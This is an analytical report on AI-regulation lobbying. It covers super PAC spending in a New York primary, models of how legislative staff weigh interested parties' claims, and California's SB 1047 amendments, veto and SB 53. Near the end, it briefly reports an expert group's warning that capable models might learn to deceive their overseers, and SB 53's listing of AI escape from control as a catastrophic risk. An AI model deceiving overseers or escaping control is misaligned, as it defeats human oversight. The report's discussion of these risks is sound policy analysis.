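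Leading the Future's main target was Bores, who was running in the Democratic primary for a US House seat in Manhattan. It had begun advertising against him by December 2025, the month Hochul signed the RAISE Act. By mid-June 2026 it had spent $7.6 million through a subsidiary to defeat him, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to support him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million more. Leading the Future argued that Anthropic and its allies were buying Bores a seat. Bores said the contest was between two ideologies and had nothing to do with a rivalry between companies.

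*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the two networks ended up spending $21.3 million on Bores, according to election records. If Leading the Future's share stayed close to $7.6 million, about $13.7 million went to supporting him. Gioino put all outside spending on the primary at more than $40 million.

CBS News projected in *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) that Bores had lost the 23 June primary to Lasher, another Assembly member, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, had said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues" and that his side would "win either way". The result is therefore almost no evidence of whether the district's voters wanted AI regulation.

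#### What the election filings miss

Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the use of its first $20 million donation in federal races. The money went to Public First Action, the nonprofit in the network. Before then, many news readers would have assumed that Anthropic was paying for Bores's advertisements, and neither organisation had corrected earlier reports. Transformer suggested that the misunderstanding helped Public First by making it look better funded for elections than it was. In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and stated that neither donation could be used to influence any candidate's election.

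The restriction may matter less than it seems, because money for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. Outsiders can't tell how much this happened. When Transformer looked, the network's three super PACs had disclosed $3.48 million of spending, but their filings listed only one contribution from the nonprofit, of $50,000. Public First Action later said it had raised over $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Such nonprofits can also run advertisements that praise a politician without asking anyone to vote. One advertisement said New Jersey "needs leaders like" Representative Josh Gottheimer and urged voters to call him.

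Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives the largest total in circulation, more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms. The figure combines donors who disagree about regulation, so it doesn't measure spending against AI bills. If it includes Anthropic's $40 million, more than a fifth came from a company that wants stricter rules and had barred the money from being spent on candidates. The total also covers "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without revealing their donors.

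#### Whether it changed how lawmakers treat briefings

The spending could plausibly affect how staff treat a briefing. Committee consultants work for a chair who has to win elections, and a chair might be less critical of a letter from Andreessen Horowitz if the firm also funds a super PAC. Bores warned that the campaign against him would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI, and Larsen said he had stepped in because of threats to "make examples" of candidates. Nobody seems to have published evidence that a committee changed how it weighed a letter because of the spending. Finding such evidence would require interviews with staff, or a comparison of bill analyses from before and after August 2025.

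The evidence on candidates is better, and so far it shows little deterrence. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the Utah state Senate. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that challenging the industry wasn't "politically toxic". Calvin, by then at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin isn't neutral, and no one knows how Bores would have done without the attacks. Election results also don't capture lawmakers who quietly decided not to introduce a bill.

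By the autumn the networks were more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and the campaign-finance observers he interviewed thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Favouring safe seats could also be a cheap way to befriend future members of Congress. The advertisements often give lawmakers little evidence of what voters think about AI, even when the candidate they support wins. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 video campaigns, partly through Google's library. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

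Bores told Gioino that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since his defeat, as had 16 members of Congress in one week in September. The count is his own, and everyone in it was a Democrat. The 16 members contacted him after an Anthropic employee's widely reported resignation. These contacts suggest that some politicians became more interested in AI policy, but they don't show that those politicians or their staff now read briefings more sceptically.

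If the source of a briefing has an interest in the bill, staff have a reason to check its claims, but the interest doesn't show that the claims are false. Andreessen Horowitz was right that SB 1047 lacked a cost floor for fine-tuned models, and the four professors who wrote in support of the bill, with far less to gain, were wrong about it. A consultant who trusted the professors and ignored the investors' letter would have missed the gap, which Wiener later fixed.

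## How much weight to give a claim nobody has time to check

A committee consultant with a few days to write a bill analysis will leave many claims unchecked, but still has to decide how much to believe them. It helps to ask how likely a group would have been to make the same claim if it were false.

Suppose a trade group sends a staffer a letter saying that testing one frontier model costs more than $10 million. Before reading it, the staffer thought there was a 30 percent chance that the cost was that high. If the group would have written the same letter whatever the true cost, the staffer's estimate should stay at 30 percent.

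Now suppose that the group makes every such claim that is true, but fear of exposure stops it from making four false ones in five. Out of 100 claims like this one, 30 are true and the group makes all of them. The other 70 are false, and the group makes 14 of those. The staffer therefore hears 44 claims, and 30 of them are true:

30 ÷ (30 + 14) ≈ 68 percent

The starting point still matters, since a colleague who began at 10 percent would end at 36, while one who began at 60 would end at 88. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that a consultant has to estimate how much the group would lose if someone exposed a false claim. CalChamber repeated its "catch-22" argument to the Assembly after Senate staff had rejected it in print, which suggests it expected to lose very little.

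It is easy to count the same evidence twice when letters copy each other. If a second group sends the same claim because the first group asked it to, the chance that the claim is true stays at 68 percent. A staffer who treated the second letter as independent evidence would wrongly raise that estimate to 91 percent.

A staffer can learn more from an opponent's reaction than from a second letter. Suppose a safety group knows what testing costs, and objects to about nine in ten false claims but only two in ten true ones. If it has read the trade group's claim and doesn't object, the claim is very probably true. If it does object, the chance that the claim is true falls back to about where it started. If an opponent objects to every claim, its objection gives the staffer no information.

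| What the staffer learns after the trade group's letter | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 68% |
| The safety group has read the claim and doesn't object | 94% |
| The safety group doesn't object, but there is only an even chance that it read the claim | 78% |
| The safety group objects | 32% |
| An opponent that denies everything objects | 68% |

### Why an interested party might tell the truth

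Economists and political scientists have modeled when a decision-maker can rely on people with a stake in the outcome. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties whose information can be verified, so they can withhold facts but can't falsify them.

Suppose a developer's tests cost $1 million, $2 million, $3 million or $4 million. The developer has records proving the figure and wants a committee to think the cost is high. If the figure is $4 million, it shows its records. The committee can then infer that a developer who shows nothing pays at most $3 million, so a developer who pays $3 million does better by showing its records too. The same reasoning applies at $2 million. Only a developer who pays $1 million has nothing to gain from showing its records, so the committee can infer from a developer's silence that its tests cost $1 million.

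A committee that reasons this way may not need to hear from anyone else if it knows that the developer has the records and which answer the developer would like it to believe. A less sceptical or less informed committee needs to hear from others, but Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties isn't generally enough to protect it. Competition works better when the parties' interests are sharply opposed. In the example, a safety group that could prove the cost was only $1 million would do so if the developer kept quiet.

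Groups that disagree about a bill may not dispute every fact. A consultant who only weighed the letters on SB 1047 against each other would have missed the problem that Assembly staff found with the bill's fine-tuning threshold.

Most briefings also contain claims that can't be verified from the briefing alone. Vaccari (2023) writes that a decision-maker can rely on two opposed parties when both are well informed and misreporting is "prohibitively expensive". A misleading letter to a committee costs almost nothing to send, so the second condition holds only if the sender expects to be penalized for it.

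#### When checking takes time and money

*Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen, 1993) models a politician who can pay to check a claim but would rather not. The politician wants to know whether voters favour a new policy, and suspects they don't. A lobbyist knows the answer but wants the policy either way, and loses only the cost of the lobbying if the politician catches a lie.

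If the politician never checked, the lobbyist would always claim that voters were in favour, and the claim would be worthless. But if the lobbyist never lied, the politician would have no reason to pay for checking. Rasmusen therefore looks for a balance in which the lobbyist sometimes bluffs and the politician sometimes checks. His equations simplify to two results:

chance that a lobbyist's claim is true = 1 − (cost of checking ÷ cost of a mistake)

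share of claims the politician checks = 1 − (cost of lobbying ÷ value of winning)

If checking a claim is a tenth as bad for the politician as making a mistaken decision, nine claims in ten are true. If it is about a third as bad, roughly 68 percent are true, as in the earlier example. Lobbyists can therefore bluff more often on points that are hard to check or that matter little to the politician. If checking is more than half as bad as a mistake, this balance no longer holds, because the politician would not act on an unchecked claim.

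The second result is that if a letter costs a lobby 1 percent of what it would gain by winning, the politician has to check 99 percent of such claims to keep the lobby from bluffing every time. No legislative consultant with dozens of analyses to write can check that many, so some further penalty, such as lost access or a public correction, has to keep lobbies honest. If the lobbyist in Rasmusen's model also faced a penalty worth four times the value of winning when caught bluffing, the politician would need to check only about 20 percent.

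David Austen-Smith and John Wright included such a penalty in an influential 1992 model, which Rasmusen summarises. Two opposing lobbyists can each pay to learn what voters want, and the legislator sees whether they have done so. Each lobbyist then decides whether to lobby, and the legislator decides whether to check. Austen-Smith and Wright concluded that lobbying brings decisions closer to what voters want on average, but sometimes causes mistakes.

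Sloof (1997), in *Competitive lobbying for a legislator's vote*, found a flaw in their analysis. Correcting it supported their finding that often only one side lobbies, usually the one that starts at a disadvantage, while the favoured side speaks up mainly to counter it. But the correction also showed that raising the stakes for the lobbies can make a correct decision less likely. Sloof's result gives staff a reason to be careful about how they interpret silence, because a group that expects to win may see no need to answer a false claim. The 94 percent in the table therefore applies only to an opponent that would normally object.

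#### Lobbying as help for allies

In these models lobbyists try to change minds, but real lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by treating lobbying as help. It assumes that legislators have to work to influence policy, have too little time and staff, and care about several issues, some more than others. Lobbyists specialise in a few issues and can supply research, political intelligence and labour.

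Hall and Deardorff compare a lobby's help to a matching grant. Suppose an aide has ten hours for an AI bill, and a lobby offers two hours of research and drafting for every hour the aide puts in. The aide's ten hours now produce thirty hours of work. The lobby can influence the legislature this way without changing anyone's opinion, because the aide may move hours to the AI bill from, say, a water bill, where each hour produces less.

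On this account, a lobby gives the most material to offices that already share its aims. Those offices have good reason to trust its motives but are badly placed to notice a mistake they share with it. Hall and Deardorff note that lying can ruin a lobbyist in Congress, but that threat does little to prevent an honest error. Wiener and Assembly staff shared such an error about SB 1047's $100 million floor, and an opponent pointed it out.

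### When neither side knows the answer

In the persuasion models, at least one party knows the truth or can learn it by spending time or money. Nobody knew in 2024 whether SB 1047 would drive investment out of California, or whether the next generation of AI models would help someone cause mass casualties. Several of the persuasion models' conclusions don't hold for such forecasts.

An opponent's silence is weak evidence if the opponent doesn't know the answer either. The reasoning about hidden records also fails, because a group can't hide proof that doesn't exist. Fear of exposure doesn't deter a group that sincerely believes its own forecast. Suppose 95 percent of venture firms would predict an exodus if one were coming, and 90 percent would predict it if one weren't. A staffer who thought an exodus was 30 percent likely should then raise that estimate to only 31 percent after hearing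 a firm predict one. The same arithmetic applies to a safety group that would have warned of catastrophe whether or not one was coming.

Rasmusen points out that reputation can keep a lobbyist honest only if the politician eventually learns the truth or sometimes checks. This affects the two sides of an AI bill differently. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, nobody could test its opponents' forecasts of what it would do to California. Its supporters' forecasts of how capable AI would become didn't depend on the bill, so later models could confirm or contradict them. When a bill passes, its opponents' forecasts can be tested too, though a change in investment may have many other causes.

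Groups that make forecasts can also supply some relevant facts if staff ask. A venture firm can find out how many of its companies have spent $100 million on a single training run, and a developer knows how its models did on tests for dangerous abilities. Staff can learn more from a refusal to provide these facts than from a refusal to defend a forecast.

### What surveys and experiments have found

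The best-known survey of how interest groups affect staff judgment concerns public opinion. In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors what share of their constituents supported each of five policies, then compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys (*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, 2018). Only 9.6 percent of those invited took part, for a sample of 101 staffers from 91 offices.

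Ninety-one percent of the staffers underestimated public support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 percent underestimated support for limiting carbon dioxide emissions. Staffers with more experience in Congress were no more accurate. Their own opinions influenced their estimates, which differed by 17 to 36 percentage points between those who agreed with a policy and those who didn't.

Staffers who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and other mass-membership groups tended to make larger errors. This doesn't show that relying on those groups caused the errors, and Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of business groups from that of conservative ones.

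The survey also included two experiments. In one, staffers imagined receiving letters about a bill. When the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62 percent thought them at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. The figure was 34 percent for letters from ordinary constituents and 29 percent for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Between 17 and 36 staffers saw each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gaps were statistically significant.

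The other experiment covered a subject that staffers might not be honest about. Half of them saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a business representative, and said how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The rest saw the same list with a fifth item, a group that had contributed to their member's campaign. The average count was 2.84 for the short list and 3.30 for the long one, which implies that about 45 percent of staffers had gained a new perspective from a contributor. With so few respondents, the true figure could be anywhere from almost none to nearly all. The experiment also didn't test whether the contributions played any role.

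Committee consultants in Sacramento have a different job from the congressional staff in the study, and can correct a mistake about a bill by reading it. The study is most relevant to the many letters from startup founders. If congressional staff overrate letters from a company's employees as a guide to public opinion, state staff might overrate founders' letters as a guide to the technology industry, though the study didn't test this. Staff also help choose what they hear. Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* that congressional offices seek out stakeholders' opinions as well as recording the ones that arrive.

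#### Briefings from lobbyists and from staff

Experiments in state legislatures more closely resemble a member reading a briefing. For *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four such experiments between 2016 and 2018 with three real lobbyists, on bills that mattered to the lobbyists' causes or clients.

The most informative experiment took place in the lower house of a southern state and covered 81 of its 99 members. The researchers chose 16 bills that would benefit veterans and randomly assigned some members to a briefing on four of the bills. A disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues briefed some of those members in person, and a staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave others the same information. The researchers then recorded which members cosponsored the bills.

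The campaigner's briefings had no detectable effect. The staffer happened to cover more of the popular bills. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that his briefings raised support by about 4 percentage points. Without the adjustment, the difference was over 10 points.

The other three experiments took place in a northern legislature and included about 200 members each. A college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association emailed members research on higher education funding and asked them to support it on Twitter. The research had no detectable effect here either, and in the last experiment nobody tweeted. One of the research sheets said that a grant programme had helped create 10,000 jobs, which is the kind of claim a consultant would want to check.

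Tweeting is a minor act, and many members may not have read the emails. Camp and colleagues point out that their lobbyists approached members late, when the bills were largely written. Lobbyists may have more influence earlier, while staff are still drafting and amending, which is when committee consultants deal with lobbyists. The researchers also cite another team's experiment, in which taking legislative staff to dinner changed positions but lobbying them in the capitol building did not.

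The contrast between the campaigner and the staffer depends on only two people, and the trusted staffer was apparently one of the researchers. Camp and colleagues write that the same staffer had taken part in an earlier experiment by Zelizer. In a Niskanen Center interview, *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer says that he worked for a caucus in a southern legislature and met about 75 legislators himself. Members may have responded to the staffer's manner or knowledge as much as to his position.

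The earlier experiment supports the finding that a briefing from inside the legislature can change what members do. The briefings raised cosponsorship of veterans' bills by about 5 percentage points, when members on average cosponsored nearly 10 percent of them. Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), reports that information influenced members most on bills they were already inclined to support.

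If members discount what lobbyists tell them but trust staff, they will probably give a lobby's claim more weight when a consultant repeats it in the staff comments of a bill analysis than when they read it in the lobby's own letter, even if nobody has checked it. The experiments did not test this, since members in them heard the staffer in person and the bills were about veterans. But it is a reason for consultants to give priority to checking the claims they adopt over the ones they only quote.

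#### How legislators and staff respond to policy briefs

Public health researchers have tested the format of written briefs. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, a review of six randomised trials, describes a trial that Brownson and colleagues published in 2011. They emailed legislators, legislative staff and executive officials one of four briefs on breast cancer screening. Each brief either focused on data or told a story, and used either state or local figures. The researchers then asked recipients whether the brief was clear and attractive and whether it had held their attention.

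A later trial, *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, emailed state legislators about child maltreatment. Some received figures and economic costs for their own state, others received only the figures for their state, and the rest received national figures. The effects on whether legislators engaged with the material differed by party.

These trials can help a lobby or a university write a brief that people will read. They are less useful to the reader, because a false brief can also be clear, attractive and full of local figures. A trial that measured how well staff could tell true claims about an AI bill from false ones would be much more useful. It could also test whether seeing the other side's reply helped.

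Morshed, Dodson and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Research Framing Preferences and Information Use of State Legislators*, surveyed 265 state legislators and 77 advocates who worked on cancer control. The advocates looked for and used research more often than the legislators did. An advocate for or against an AI bill may likewise know the studies better than legislators do, and be able to choose which ones to mention. The legislators used legislative research bureaus more than the advocates did, and bureau staff could look for studies that an advocate left out.

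### What staff can do without an answer

How sure staff need to be about a claim depends on what they would do with the answer. Suppose opponents say that a clause would cripple small companies, and the bill's author could add an exemption. If the claim is true, leaving the clause alone does four units of harm. If it's false, the exemption does one unit by weakening the bill. Adding the exemption is worthwhile if the claim has more than a 20 percent chance of being true, so a staffer who puts the chance at 30 percent can recommend it without checking further. If the exemption would do as much harm as the clause, the chance would have to exceed 50 percent, and checking could change the recommendation.

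When a claim could change the recommendation, staff can send it to the other side and ask for a written answer to its strongest point. If the opponent stays silent, staff at least know it has seen the claim, so its silence is stronger evidence (94 percent rather than 78 percent in the earlier example). A written answer can also narrow the dispute, as Andreessen Horowitz's reply to Wiener did on perjury. But that reply came a month after his letter, and a consultant usually has far less time. The method also favours groups that have lawyers available, so a small nonprofit's silence may only mean that nobody was free to write.

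Staff can send one email asking a group for the clause or dataset behind its claim. A group that can't identify the clause probably hasn't read the bill closely. A failure to provide data is harder to interpret, because a company may have a genuine figure that it doesn't want competitors to see. Staff could accept a range, or ask the company to show its records to an independent expert, though finding one takes time. They should count a refusal against the claim only if the company could have answered without exposing sensitive information.

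If there's no time for either, staff can note in the analysis what they didn't check, as Assembly staff did with the leaked GPT-4 figures. One such sentence beside a cost estimate or a forecast would keep members from mistaking a quotation for a finding, and would show the next committee where to start. The drawback is mostly political, since admitting doubt gives the bill's opponents something to quote, and the chair may not welcome it.

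Delay is worth considering if someone is likely to produce the missing evidence in the meantime. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the second year of a two-year session, so holding it past the end of August would have forced him to start again with a new bill. If the risks were real, Californians would also have gone without the bill's protections during the delay. A legislature that postponed every bill with an unresolved dispute would reward opponents for raising claims that nobody could settle.

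Staff can also redraft a bill so that less depends on the disputed fact. If they can't tell whether testing costs $1 million or $10 million, they could require it only of companies that could afford $10 million. If they doubt that a computing threshold identifies dangerous models, they could give the threshold an expiry date or let a regulator adjust it within limits. They could also require developers to report their costs and test results, which would give a later legislature better evidence. But a cost-based exemption may cover a company whose model is dangerous, and a regulator's discretion makes the rules harder to predict. Extra conditions also make drafting mistakes more likely, especially late in the session, as happened with SB 1047's $10 million floor.

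## What the rival claims changed: amendments, a veto and later bills

By August 2024, opponents of SB 1047 had been sending briefings for about five months. Wiener then rewrote large parts of the bill before the Assembly voted on it, and his changes are the best record of which objections he chose to address.

### The August amendments

Campus Technology listed the main changes when the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The table shows the amendments next to the objections that came before them. The last row covers provisions that Wiener kept.

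| Provision before August | Who had objected | Was the objection accurate? | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | Mostly. Its powers were wide, but Andreessen Horowitz was wrong that they had no limits | Some of its powers went to the Government Operations Agency, with a new Board of Frontier Models |
| "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic's was. Andreessen Horowitz described the standard as proof of safety, which it wasn't | "Reasonable care", which depends partly on the quality of the developer's safety protocol |
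| Penalties before any harm | Anthropic | Yes | Penalties only after harm or under an imminent threat, though the Attorney General could still seek court orders earlier |
| Certificates under penalty of perjury | CalChamber, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Only in the mild versions | Civil penalties for false statements |
| No cost floor for fine-tuned models | Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic | Yes | A floor of $10 million |
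| Shutdown of "a covered model" | AI Alliance, Li, Lofgren | Partly, because the wording was ambiguous | Shutdown only of models the developer controls |
| Safety protocols that went to the state | Anthropic, which wanted them public | Yes | Developers also publish a redacted version |
| Incident reports within 72 hours, customer checks by cloud companies, broad whistleblower rules | Anthropic | Yes about the text. The size of the burden is a matter of opinion | No substantial change |

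Anthropic probably did more than any other company to shape this list. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill but would if the Legislature made all its proposed changes. The company wanted to keep what it called the "safety core". Under its proposal, developers would have to publish a safety plan and describe it honestly, but the state wouldn't decide what went into the plan. If a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

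Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough to write detailed rules. Its leaders had spent months drafting its safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. This is useful evidence because few other companies had tried to apply such a policy, but Anthropic would have had to follow the rules it was arguing against.

The proposal has a weakness that Anthropic didn't discuss. Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A developer worth $1 billion has as much to lose from a $1 billion disaster as from a $100 billion one, so it may spend too little on preventing the larger one. Rules that apply before any harm occurs don't depend on the developer's wealth in the same way, which is a reason to keep some of them.

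Wiener accepted much of the list. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway" between the original and Anthropic's own version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although the company was not certain of this. Anthropic still worried that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm occurred. It also thought the Government Operations Agency might indirectly dictate safety practices through binding rules for auditors.

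One of Anthropic's smaller requests concerned a "potential catch-22". CalChamber had used the same term about training, but it was describing a duty that the bill had never contained. Anthropic feared, more narrowly, that a reader could take the bill to forbid outside experts from testing a model until someone had tested it. The final text made an exception for reasonable evaluation, which seems to settle Anthropic's point.

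Accurate objections succeeded somewhat more often than inaccurate ones. Wiener fixed the two clearest drafting problems, the missing cost floor and the ambiguous shutdown clause. But he also dropped the perjury clause, which opponents had mostly misdescribed, and kept the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had described correctly. The changes track Anthropic's requests more closely than they track accuracy, since the company asked in its letter for every change in the table except the shutdown wording. Anthropic read the text carefully, proposed replacements and offered its support in return. Eight rows from one bill are too few to tell which of these mattered most.

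The changes moved Anthropic to cautious approval but won over few of the others. On 23 August CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, published a floor alert that acknowledged the amendments but maintained the business coalition's opposition. Four days later, eight organisations told Newsom in a letter published by the R Street Institute that the amendments couldn't fix the bill's basic fault, which was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

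The eight organisations also criticised the bill's drafting, saying nobody could establish the "average market price" of cloud computing because large customers negotiate their own terms. They were right about how companies buy computing, but training a model with 10^26 FLOP would have cost roughly $139 million or more at 2024 prices, so the exact average would seldom have decided whether the bill covered the model.

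Amendments can end opposition when the opponents mainly dislike the details. Senator Josh Becker said that after negotiations, technology groups withdrew their opposition to his bill on labelling AI-generated content, Andrews reported in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. But many opponents of SB 1047 objected to any state regulation of how companies develop models, so Wiener could not have satisfied them without giving up the bill.

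### How claims gained authority

In the same weeks, opponents began to cite one another. On 7 August, in the letter published by the House Science Committee, Lofgren wrote that the bill "requires firms to adhere to voluntary guidance" that didn't yet exist. She meant guidance from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Since June the bill had required developers only to consider such guidance, as Anthropic had correctly said two weeks earlier. Lofgren's claim that the guidance didn't yet exist was better supported, since NIST's most relevant document was still a draft.

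CalChamber passed her statement on to its members within days, in an article that also summarised Li's essay in Fortune. A few paragraphs earlier in the article, CalChamber wrongly told members that developers had to make a "positive safety determination" before training. The Assembly privacy committee had removed that requirement seven weeks before.

Eight House Democrats made the claim about guidance in their 15 August letter to Newsom, according to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, which attacks Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against the bill. The next day Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" (Silicon Republic, *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill*, 2024). Lovely notes that she cited both Li and the House members.

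On 21 August OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that it shared Lofgren's concerns and that Pelosi and other members of California's congressional delegation also opposed the bill. It quoted Lofgren's warning of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from the state. It left out her only example, which was that Meta had withheld a model from Europe.

OpenAI was one of the few companies the bill would have covered, so it knew better than Lofgren whether it would leave. Yet it quoted Lofgren's forecast of what such companies might do instead of stating its own plans. A consultant could have asked OpenAI whether it planned to move or to withhold a model, and on what terms it would drop those plans.

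Opponents went on to cite more authorities, but most of their later letters added little analysis of the bill's text. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited another House Democrat, Ro Khanna, alongside Lofgren. Two more trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), cited the eight House members when they asked for a veto on 30 August, as the R Street coalition had done. A later opposition article, which Publicnow reposted, listed Li, Lofgren and Pelosi under the heading "Leaders in Opposition".

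Lovely argues that Andreessen Horowitz started the misleading claims and more reputable people then spread them. The overlap in arguments and the firm's investment in Li's company fit this account. Government Technology also wrote that the House members' arguments appeared to echo those of large technology companies. But Lofgren's first letter came only a day after Li's essay and cites neither Li nor the firm. Its footnotes refer to a preprint, a federal report, a Google research article and a news story.

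Lofgren and Eshoo later said they had relied heavily on their committee's own scientists, engineers and lawyers, and that the committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus. Their staff also talked regularly to venture capitalists, so the firm may have influenced them. It is more likely that Lofgren formed her own view, partly from conversations with industry, and that industry then found it more useful to quote her than to make the case itself. She misread the clause on guidance despite having expert staff.

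Supporters passed errors along in the same way. Lovely's article about other people's falsehoods rebuts the claim about open source by quoting Wiener, who said the bill had "never" required developers to keep shutdown powers over derivatives outside their control. The spring text had required this. Lovely repeated the error because Lovely trusted Wiener, who had written the bill.

### The veto message

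The amended bill passed both houses easily. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, puts the Assembly vote at 49–15, one vote off Tech Policy Press's count. Both counts fall short of the 54 votes the Assembly needs to override a veto.

When Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September, his main objection was that it covered too few models. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. Startup investors had argued nearly the opposite, that the bill would affect even small companies.

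He also objected that the bill ignored how companies used a model, such as in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted regulation to be based on "empirical evidence and science" and to adapt as the technology changed.

| Argument in the briefings | Newsom's message |
|---|---|
| The science is too immature to support the bill | Accepted in part, through his call for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities |
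| The bill could hold back innovation | Accepted, in general terms |
| Only Congress should regulate these risks | Rejected. A "California-only approach may well be warranted" |
| The dangers are imaginary | Rejected |
| Developers could go to jail | Not mentioned |
| The bill would end open-source AI | Not mentioned |
| Companies would leave California | Not mentioned |

His point about evidence was fair in 2024, as was Lofgren's similar objection. His point about settings works for a model that approves loans, but not for the harms the bill listed. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot at home, so a rule based on where a company deploys its model would miss that danger.

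Newsom's complaint about small models is harder to accept at face value. His veto left both small and large models unregulated. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. He may have thought that gaps in coverage mattered less in a lighter law, but SB 53 did less about small developers than his veto message had seemed to ask for.

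#### Did the briefings cause the veto?

The best evidence that wording from the briefings reached Newsom's veto message is a phrase Lofgren had used earlier. She told Wiener that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same eight words to describe what the federal AI Safety Institute was working on. The wording is unusual enough that coincidence is unlikely. Newsom's staff may have seen it in material from CalChamber and others, who had quoted Lofgren's sentence.

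Newsom also wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Encina's study for the opposition had given the same figure for the 50 most promising private AI companies. Both probably took it from the same published ranking, so the match is weaker evidence that he read the study.

Opponents also had access to Governor Newsom. According to Lovely, Andreessen Horowitz hired one of his closest advisers as a lobbyist. Eight members of Congress from Newsom's own party were among those who asked him to veto the bill, and Pelosi, perhaps the most influential Democrat in the state, had publicly condemned it. This access doesn't show what Newsom thought of the opponents' arguments.

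Newsom didn't use the claims that opponents had repeated most often, and he explicitly rejected two of them. OpenAI's letter had mainly argued that Congress should act instead, and the R Street coalition had called the harms "entirely theoretical". Newsom said that he disagreed with both kinds of argument and that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe.

The message's omission of these claims is only weak evidence that they didn't influence Newsom. Wiener had already removed the perjury clause and narrowed the shutdown duty, so Newsom had little reason to mention either. A veto message is also a public justification, so it may leave out the reasons that mattered most, and a governor who feared that companies would leave might prefer not to say so.

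Lofgren's letter probably influenced how Newsom explained the veto, and perhaps how he thought about it. But the evidence doesn't show that he would have signed the bill without the lobbying. Drafts of the veto message or interviews with his advisers could settle more of this than rereading the letters.

### An outside check

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to advise on frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its final report in June 2025.

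Li wasn't a neutral choice, since she had written an essay against SB 1047 and had backing from Andreessen Horowitz. Yet the group's advice supported mandatory incident reports and warned that capable models might learn to deceive the people overseeing them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted long passages of the advice, including both of these points, in its analysis of SB 53.

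The experts judged evidence by "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. This test excludes the weakest safety claims, since a chatbot that repeats a textbook adds little danger. It is also hard to meet because it requires controlled comparisons.

The experts also noted that tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer, and that AI developers have "the most holistic information" about their own models. If so, a legislature that waits for independent proof may wait a long time. The experts therefore recommended disclosure and incident reporting, which would give later lawmakers better evidence than rival letters.

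SB 53 followed much of this advice. Committee staff compared the bill with the report section by section, which makes the departures easy to find.

| What the experts advised | SB 53 on 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ask what risk a model adds | Limits catastrophic risk to help with weapons, unsupervised crimes or cyberattacks, and escape from control. Excludes information that people can find elsewhere |
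| Be wary of thresholds based on the size of the developer | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Make thresholds easy to change | The state's technology department recommends changes each year and the Legislature decides |
| Have outsiders evaluate safety | No compulsory audits. Developers disclose how far outsiders took part |
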